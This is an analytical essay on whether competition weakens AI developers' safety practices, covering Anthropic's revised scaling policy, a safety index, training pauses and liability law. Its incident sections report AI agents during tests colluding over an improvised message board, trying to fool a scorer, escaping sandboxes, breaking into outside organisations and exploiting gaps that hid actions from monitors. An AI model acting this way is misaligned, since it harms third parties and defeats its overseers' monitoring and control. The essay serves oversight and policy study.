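Anthropic believes that more demanding safeguards are needed to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but it won't promise to adopt them all if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack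 of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

But Anthropic also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals. It had expected clear thresholds but found a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could not say whether a model was dangerous enough to require the next set of safeguards. It also said that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards it had envisaged. For example, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting models from theft. RAND judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company with no rivals that had made Anthropic's promise would have had the same problem, and might have had to stop for years.

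Anthropic fears that if it pauses, less careful developers will overtake it, but it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had met its existing requirements alone and "at reasonable costs". So it dropped the pledge because it expected that keeping it might become ruinous, not because this had already happened.

Anthropic's account of the old policy's successes makes this more troubling. The obligation to meet ASL-3, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, led the company to build the classifiers whose computing overhead later fell to about 1%. A firm requirement produced good engineering, much as Huang would predict. Anthropic hopes its new Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set ambitious public goals, will have a similar effect, but it says they are not "hard commitments". A manager facing a launch deadline can postpone a goal much more easily than a requirement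 that must be met before launch.

Some promises remain firm. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It must also publish regular risk reports, with outside review in certain circumstances. And it has made three promises that depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a comparable "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
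| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. The economic models predict the most pressure to cut safety in that situation, and it is also where the original policy would have mattered most. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause even in cases the table doesn't cover, and the July version says it "would strongly consider" doing so. This is welcome but leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

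The promises to delay also take effect only at a very high level of capability. "Highly capable" roughly means that AI could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost, or that it has helped double the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI that only kept progress from slowing would not count as doubling it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

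In Fudenberg and Koh's model, promises that depend on a rival's behaviour can sustain restraint as long as each firm can see what the other is doing. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation applies. It also asks for "strong evidence" about all relevant competitors before it will commit to matching them, so one secretive company could keep that promise from ever taking effect. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in September might supply some of the evidence, so his proposal follows fairly naturally from the February policy.

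The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic's best reply is that it changed the policy openly before the harder requirements applied. It could instead have kept the pledge on paper and defined the later levels so loosely that it would always pass, which outsiders would have found much harder to notice. But the pledge was meant to bind the company when keeping it became inconvenient. If a company can withdraw a promise once it sees that moment coming, rivals have little reason to rely on the promise when they plan their own restraint.

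Reviewers for a July 2026 safety index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Staff and computing power for safety

A weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean less safety work, but this is hard to check because developers rarely disclose how many people and how much computing power they devote to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and press reports that month said the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

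In August 2026 OpenAI put the overhead of a new monitoring system at roughly 20%, as Constantin reported. The system's classifiers check every token (a word or part of a word) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. It accepted this overhead while racing other developers, and the figure is far higher than Anthropic's 1% for screening chats.

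However, OpenAI accepted the extra computing needed for monitoring only after an accident. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, which he described as a misjudgement rather than an attempt to save money. Still, when monitoring takes a fifth more computing power, a company has a strong incentive to believe that a model is harmless enough to run without it.

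Reports about staff are harder to interpret. On 17 August 2026, Dent relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks (*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, as Constantin noted in an update the next day (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

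The two accounts may describe much the same reorganisation. The Financial Times reported that senior staff had moved to existing teams, where they would handle cyber and biological threats. Specialists may do better work when they sit closer to the people building the models, or they may find it harder to object to a launch. Neither side gave headcounts from before and after, which would at least show whether the effort had shrunk. The newspaper also reported that several senior figures had recently left, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke. Competition may have played a part, since Anthropic's revenue was growing faster and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, but they could have left for other reasons.

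Anthropic's published figures have become less specific too. An early version of its policy gave a figure of 1% for the computing power used to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts of a real attacker, explaining that specific methods quickly go out of date. The new requirement may well be more demanding, but outsiders can no longer check it against a number. In Gan's model of three racing labs, each lab gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, but developers publish too little to show whether that assumption is roughly right or far too high.

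### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, tries to bring this scattered information together. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Companies can also answer a survey. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

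| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | D |
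| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade, three got the same and only Meta improved. Letter grades exaggerate small differences, so these counts may overstate the decline. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score only 0.02 points short of a C+, and Meta reached a D+ by the same margin. Meta also rose in the ranking even though the reviewers counted it among the companies that had weakened their commitments to pause, so a company's overall grade can improve while an important promise gets weaker.

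The Index also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and on the others, experts can hardly give credit for work they don't know about. If most of OpenAI's safety work really is unpublished, its grade may be too low. A company could also raise its grade by answering the survey more fully. Five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), which makes comparisons with earlier years harder.

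eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform, since they combine technical assessments with governance and transparency. OpenAI came second in the same month that its agents attacked Hugging Face. Sceptics can also point out that the institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and that a panel it selects may share its view of what good safety looks like. The very low grades for existential safety depend especially on that view, because someone who considers the danger remote would not mark a company down for lacking a plan.

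Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best grades even though they compete about as fiercely as anyone in the industry. This counts against the simplest worry, that the companies under the most pressure take the least care. But they are also rich and closely watched, and Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, all of which could help explain their grades. A fairer test would track each company's safety work as its lead over its rivals grew or shrank, which would require far more than two sets of grades seven months apart.

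## The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both developers stopped some of their training in response, and OpenAI did so again in September. These events show which precautions were missing and how much had to go wrong before a developer stopped, but they can't show how carefully either company would have worked without rivals.

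### How OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had removed some of the agents' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

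Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and many began looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack could not have raised their scores because the scorer didn't check what they were trying to fake. During the attack, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, OpenAI wrote in its technical report.

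OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
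| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which they traced to the test | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the test that day and linked it to Hugging Face the next |

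The restart on 7 July is the hardest of these decisions to defend. OpenAI resumed testing two days after learning that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure during a test. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The barriers around the agents were too weak for models this capable. OpenAI is now adding independent layers, so that a single failure doesn't let an agent out. OpenAI also hadn't run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because it had already improved its monitoring with hindsight.

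OpenAI was slow to disclose the incident mainly because it was slow to detect it. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day.

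OpenAI's summary attributes the incident to cheating by the models, gaps in monitoring, previously unknown software flaws and a poor response to early warnings. It doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor, but neither OpenAI's investigation nor the one by Wijk and colleagues was designed to find out whether staff were in a hurry. OpenAI's technical report mainly covers technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of such incidents to a separate review. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their scope didn't include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

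The known facts fit more than one explanation. Pressure to ship is an unlikely cause, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Pressure to get on with research is still possible. The staff who let the test continue in June may also have misjudged the danger, as OpenAI's chief scientist says the company did. Either haste or complacency could have led to the same mistake, and only records of who decided what, and why, could show which was responsible.

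### What Anthropic found when it checked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't notice any of them until July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed them either.

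The main missing precaution was a correctly configured test environment. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. Nobody properly checked this before the tests began or watched the runs in real time. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

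Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told something false about their situation. But Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real, whereas a newer research model stopped once it recognised this. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

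Huang advises against releasing a model without confidence in it, but a company can follow that advice sincerely and still release a model it should have held back. Anthropic had tested its models and had some reason for confidence, but its tests had missed the behaviour that mattered.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so they could not have relied on a sealed environment as the safeguard. A test like this needs clear limits on what the model may interact with and a monitor that stops the model when it crosses them. Anthropic now asks outside testers for both.

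Anthropic's August post suggests that time pressure may have contributed to the three break-ins, though the company's report on them doesn't name it as a cause. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and settings in which it trains its models, "faster than our systems could vet them". Some rewarded cheating, and others contained tasks that a model couldn't complete honestly. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the incidents.

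To test this idea, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that careless training can produce this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because Anthropic's normal training contains a much smaller proportion of flawed tasks.

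Even so, this is the closest either company has come to admitting that it moved too fast for its safety work. The admission concerns the speed of capability development, since the problem arose in training, long before any launch. Anthropic doesn't say it was hurrying because of rivals, and a company without rivals could also have produced training tasks faster than it could check them. But such a company would have had less to lose by waiting for its reviewers to catch up.

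The Decoder reported that METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine the training data. This access would help explain why models misbehave. To learn about the role of competition, investigators would also need to interview managers and read their schedules.

### What incident counts can tell us

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Developers may have been taking less care, but the count also rises when more people use AI or when journalists take more interest in its failures. If AI use had doubled over the same year, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. The count also gives a minor mishap the same weight as an attack by 700 agents.

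Incident counts also depend on how entries are dated and what counts as one incident. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated 1 September but covers break-ins at three organisations between April and July. Someone who counted entries by date would find one incident in September and none in the spring.

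The counts also depend on whether developers look for incidents. METR has listed 44 cases in which big developers' agents defied their users, got out of a test or passed off false results, according to The Decoder. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Organisations and incidents are different units, but 100 is a large number for one company's review when the AI Index found 362 incidents in all of 2025. The totals for 2026 will probably rise sharply, and part of the rise will be good news because it will come from developers finally checking.

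### What the developers stopped

Both companies stopped particular kinds of work and let others continue.

| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | What resumed or continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used in its main reinforcement learning | About a month | Environments with problems returned only after repairs |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | All cybersecurity tests | Briefly for internal tests, longer for outside ones | Both had resumed by 31 August |
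| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and product work continued |
| OpenAI, from about 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |

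Anthropic didn't publicise the April freeze until August. Before the freeze, its automatic reviews had been flagging faulty training environments faster than people could fix them, and some runs had accidentally trained models on their own chains of thought, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, after seeing signs of cheating.

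Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned this alongside the pauses that followed the summer's incidents. But by Anthropic's account, the wider security effort began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. The company had therefore started to put safety ahead of some product work before it knew its models had broken into anything.

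OpenAI's summer restrictions went further than the widely reported two-week pause. On 20 July it shut down the service it used to run training tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wanted time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring.

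The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The largest run was still on hold on 26 August. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued in the meantime.

The September pause followed a smaller incident. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI says it contained the problem. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September. If both dates are right, OpenAI waited 18 days before stopping, but NDTV's date may be a misprint for 20 September.

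Meta delayed Muse, and OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions held up a release rather than training. These cases are the closest to Huang's advice not to ship a product before it is ready, but such delays may do nothing to prevent the kind of accident that hit Hugging Face.

Neither company seems to have waited for the other to stop. OpenAI revealed its two-week pause only when it was over. Anthropic revealed its pause after most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, and Nolan (2026) described it as the second leading lab to reveal a training pause. The companies may have talked privately, but neither publicly made its pause conditional on a rival's. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, so it evidently didn't need the pledge to stop some of its training in April.

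This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that developers can show restraint on their own. It also shows that a rival could have learned little in time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can sustain restraint by watching one another, but that doesn't work if they announce their pauses only afterwards.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, and Anthropic hasn't published one for its own measures. If Anthropic's 150 engineers spent an average of two months on security and related work, the company gave up roughly 25 person-years of product development. That is a lot, but not crippling for a frontier developer, and some of the engineers' work will have made the products more reliable.

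OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI had been three months ahead of a rival that kept working at full speed, the pauses would have used up more than a quarter of its lead. This is an upper estimate, because the pauses did not cover all of OpenAI's research and staff did useful work in the meantime. OpenAI would have lost less of its lead if the rival had also been pausing, as Anthropic was for part of the summer.

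The permanent safeguards may use more resources than the pauses did. If OpenAI can't get more chips, the 20% overhead of its new monitoring will slow its work by a sixth, or about 61 days a year. That figure applies only to monitored work, and a rich company can offset the overhead by buying more chips, which wouldn't recover the time lost to a pause. Still, it suggests that the temptation to cut safeguards to stay competitive won't end when training resumes. A manager who wants to go faster next year could gain more by reducing the monitoring than by skipping another 11-day pause, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

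The companies' revenue and valuations don't show that OpenAI's caution drove customers away. Anthropic's revenue was already growing faster than OpenAI's in August, but customers that month were paying for models whose main training had finished earlier, and OpenAI's product teams were still at work. A training pause would affect sales mostly by delaying a later model or making it less capable, and that effect might not appear for months.

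Anthropic is also a poor comparison, because it paused some of its own training that summer. Besides pausing, OpenAI had caused an embarrassing attack and lost senior staff, and it was preparing to launch Astra. A rise or fall in its revenue growth could reflect any of these. Its valuation would be even harder to interpret, since investors might value a company less because of the delay or more because it avoided a worse accident.

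The same difficulty applies to rivals' launches. A competitor that released a strong model in September would have done most of the work before it heard about OpenAI's pause. The launch might take customers from OpenAI, but it wouldn't show that the pause had let the competitor catch up.

The developers could make the effect easier to measure by publishing the originally planned and actual dates of their training runs and releases. Outsiders could then see how long each pause delayed the next model, and whether customers left in the meantime. Developers have good commercial reasons not to publish such plans, but they could show them to an embedded evaluator.

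Anthropic at least accepts that there is something to measure. It defines pacing within a company as decisions that "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", so it thinks the choice is sometimes real.

### Whether they stopped in time

OpenAI had promised to slow or stop development if it could not make a system safe enough, and it says that it "put this commitment into action" with its August pause. On this view, the year went roughly as Huang would want, because the companies found that their engineering wasn't good enough, stopped to improve it and then continued.

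Anthropic's April freeze is the best evidence for this account. The company interrupted valuable work because its own checks had found a problem, with no public scandal forcing it to. OpenAI's handling of Astra also supports the account. On 7 August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the Critical threshold and extended its monitoring to everything the model did with tools.

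On the sceptical account, developers stop only after hurting someone else, and then only briefly. OpenAI's conduct in June and July fits this account well. The company restarted its tests within two days of agents taking over part of its own infrastructure. It shut down services, paused training and redirected staff only after learning that the agents had also broken into Hugging Face. If containment is a baseline requirement for running an experiment, as Huang told Klein, OpenAI should have stopped on 27 June, or 5 July at the latest.

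The company did become quicker to stop. In early July, it closed its cyber tests for no more than a couple of days over administrator-level control of an internal service. In September, it halted its most capable models for 11 days over limited internet access. Embarrassment may partly explain the change, since another attack so soon would have been disastrous for its reputation. But if embarrassment makes a company stop earlier, it has some of the same effect as a baseline requirement.

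A pause should be judged by the state of the system when training resumes, not by its length alone. If engineers can fix a fault in 11 days, waiting for 12 adds no safety. OpenAI restarted at least some work in August before the environment was secure. It had spent weeks strengthening its research environments, yet in September a model got onto the internet through a configuration error. When OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its defences, they found more ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

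By October, OpenAI had said that it had fixed the flaws its agents found, and that the agents had no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that, in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

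Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI says it needs more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest runs, but it didn't say in its August announcement how much would be enough. A safety case could fill this gap. Before a large training run, the company would set out its argument that the run was safe enough, with evidence for each step, and an outside evaluator could look for weak points.

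Without something like this, outsiders can't tell whether a developer resumed because it had solved the problem or because it was unwilling to wait any longer. The pauses of 2026 were short enough that the two could easily look the same. A harder test would come if a developer found a fault in its best model that it didn't know how to fix, while a rival was a few weeks behind.

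## Whether markets, courts and laws penalise unsafe AI products

Huang expects a developer in that position to hold the model back, because releasing it would be bad for business. "The market forces are already there," he said at Dreamforce, according to Business Today. Market pressure works best when the people a product harms are also the people who pay for it, since they can take their money elsewhere. Bystanders who are harmed must rely on courts and governments.

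### What customers and investors notice

A company that gives an AI agent access to its files soon notices if the agent invents figures, leaks secrets or deletes a database. The company can demand a refund or switch to another developer, so developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent these failures whether or not the law requires it.

Investors also react to public failures. In February 2023, an advertisement showed Google's chatbot Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. But Microsoft had unveiled an AI-powered search engine the day before the loss, so investors were probably also worried that Google was falling behind, and that worry gives a company a reason to hurry.

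Some users choose a developer for its principles. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Claude soon topped Apple's US chart of free apps, and some ChatGPT users said they were leaving because OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. However, the dispute was about how a government may use a model, not how carefully either company had tested it.

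Rare failures are much harder for customers to judge. Suppose one agent causes a serious accident once in 100,000 tasks and its rival does so once in 10,000. A business that tries each on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no accident from the first and a 90% chance of seeing none from the second. The second agent is ten times as dangerous, but both will probably look the same in the trial. The business also can't see whether the developer tested the model for a week or for six months.

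Insurers could help penalise unsafe AI products, because they can compare claims from thousands of businesses and charge a business more when its AI supplier is careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the nuclear industry, where insurers and lenders increasingly look at how well an operator manages its risks, and good records can make insurance cheaper or easier to get. But in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Such exclusions show that insurers take the risk seriously, but they treat customers of careful and careless developers alike. They could still help indirectly if businesses without cover demand that their AI suppliers accept the risk.

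Investors' expectations, by contrast, push companies to put speed ahead of safety. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they could justify only by offering ever better models. She also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. A 10% annual return on $7 trillion would require $700 billion in profit a year. A manager who delays a model for safety reasons has to explain the delay to investors who expect returns of that kind.

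A company that sells shares must also tell investors about its important risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. This gives managers a reason to be candid about dangers, although a company can disclose a danger fully and still do little to reduce it.

### Harms that buyers don't price

Even a perfectly informed customer would not pay much to protect strangers. Suppose a careful agent costs $100 and causes $1 of expected harm to outsiders, while a careless one costs $95 and causes $20. The careless agent costs society $115 and the careful one $101, but the customer saves $5 by choosing the careless one. More competition would make it easier for the careless agent's seller to win that customer.

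Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how a buyer's safety can differ from the public's. According to Mills, frontier developers have to stop customers from leaving for these models, which can be cheaper and which some people consider safer. A bank may reasonably feel safer running a model on its own computers, where its data stays private. But the model's developer can't monitor how people use it, and a criminal can remove its safeguards. A market that rewarded what buyers consider safe could therefore increase the danger to everyone else.

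OpenAI wasn't selling the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so customers couldn't boycott it. They could have punished OpenAI by leaving ChatGPT, but they would have had to care more about an attack on another company than about ChatGPT's quality.

### How liability works

Liability law can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. In the United States, a victim usually sues under one of two theories, or both:

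- Negligence: the company had a duty of care, meaning a duty to take reasonable precautions, and its failure to take them caused the harm.
- Product liability: the company sold a defective product, for example one with a dangerous design or without an adequate warning, and the defect caused the harm.

American courts often look at what other companies do to decide what is reasonable, but they don't have to accept common practice as good enough. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio. This was common, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. So if competition led every frontier developer to test its models for only a week, none of them could defend itself just by showing that the others did the same.

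Courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $80 million of expected harm a year, so going without it looks unreasonable. If victims always sued and won, the developer would save money by installing it. But if they won only a quarter of the time, monitoring would reduce the developer's expected damages by just $20 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer would be financially better off without it.

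Liability is weakest for very large disasters, the kind Amodei worries about most, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an accident would cause $5 trillion of harm and the developer would go bankrupt after paying $500 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of this accident by one percentage point is worth $50 billion to the public but only $5 billion to the developer. If the precaution cost $10 billion, the developer would have no financial reason to take it.

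The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what US nuclear operators owe for an accident at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap if they get certified and document their safety decisions properly. This could attract developers to stricter standards and get money to victims quickly. But as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, a cap doesn't limit the actual damage, so any safety benefit would have to come from the standards.

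### The lawsuits against AI developers

In the cases below, no court had yet held a frontier developer liable after a trial for a death or injury linked to its chatbot. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several of these cases. The table separates harm to users from harm to other people.

| Case | Who was hurt | What the plaintiffs claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A 14-year-old user | A companion chatbot contributed to his suicide | Judge allowed product claims in 2025; settled in January 2026 |
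| Raine v. OpenAI | A 16-year-old user | ChatGPT encouraged his suicide | OpenAI denies responsibility and blames misuse |
| Wan v. OpenAI | A 31-year-old user | ChatGPT coached her off epilepsy medicine | Filed in October 2026 |
| Greenwich killing | A user's mother | ChatGPT worsened the user's mental illness before he killed her and himself | OpenAI is contesting a growing number of such suits |
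| Florida State University shooting | Victims of a gunman who used ChatGPT | ChatGPT helped him or failed to recognise the threat | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims in November 2026 |
| Gates v. OpenAI | A user's husband | ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him | Filed in October 2026 |

The Wan case shows how a court could judge a developer for leaving out a safety measure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that lawyers for Wan's parents point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. The Model Spec has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to do so for prescriptions.

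A ban on all advice about medicines could also withhold useful answers from many people. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. A court would have to ask whether a narrower rule, such as refusing to plan a withdrawal from epilepsy medicine, would have prevented this death without depriving other users of much useful advice. The allegations remain unproven.

The model in the Wan case was GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from its consumer app the day after she died. Her parents' suit is one of a number of claims about GPT-4o's behaviour. OpenAI's safety team reportedly squeezed its tests of the model for catastrophic risks into one week. Those tests probably had little to do with medical advice or flattering vulnerable users, so rushing them doesn't explain the alleged harm. But plaintiffs in such cases can often obtain internal records, and may eventually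 learn from them whether managers cut other tests because of a launch date.

Cases about bystanders are harder to win because another person directly harmed the victim. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A month later, the company said that the victims' amended claims also failed under established law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If courts accept that ChatGPT isn't a product, victims will have to rely more on negligence claims, which require proof that OpenAI was careless.

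OpenAI's argument has some force. A library isn't responsible for every crime that someone plans with its books, and a company that had to pay for every misuse might refuse many harmless questions. But a chatbot, unlike a book, can talk with someone for weeks and adapt to their plans. Kierans and colleagues also note that nuclear operators can be liable for what third parties do if the operators' own security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would let courts consider whether the safeguards were good enough, instead of ending the case because someone else committed the crime.

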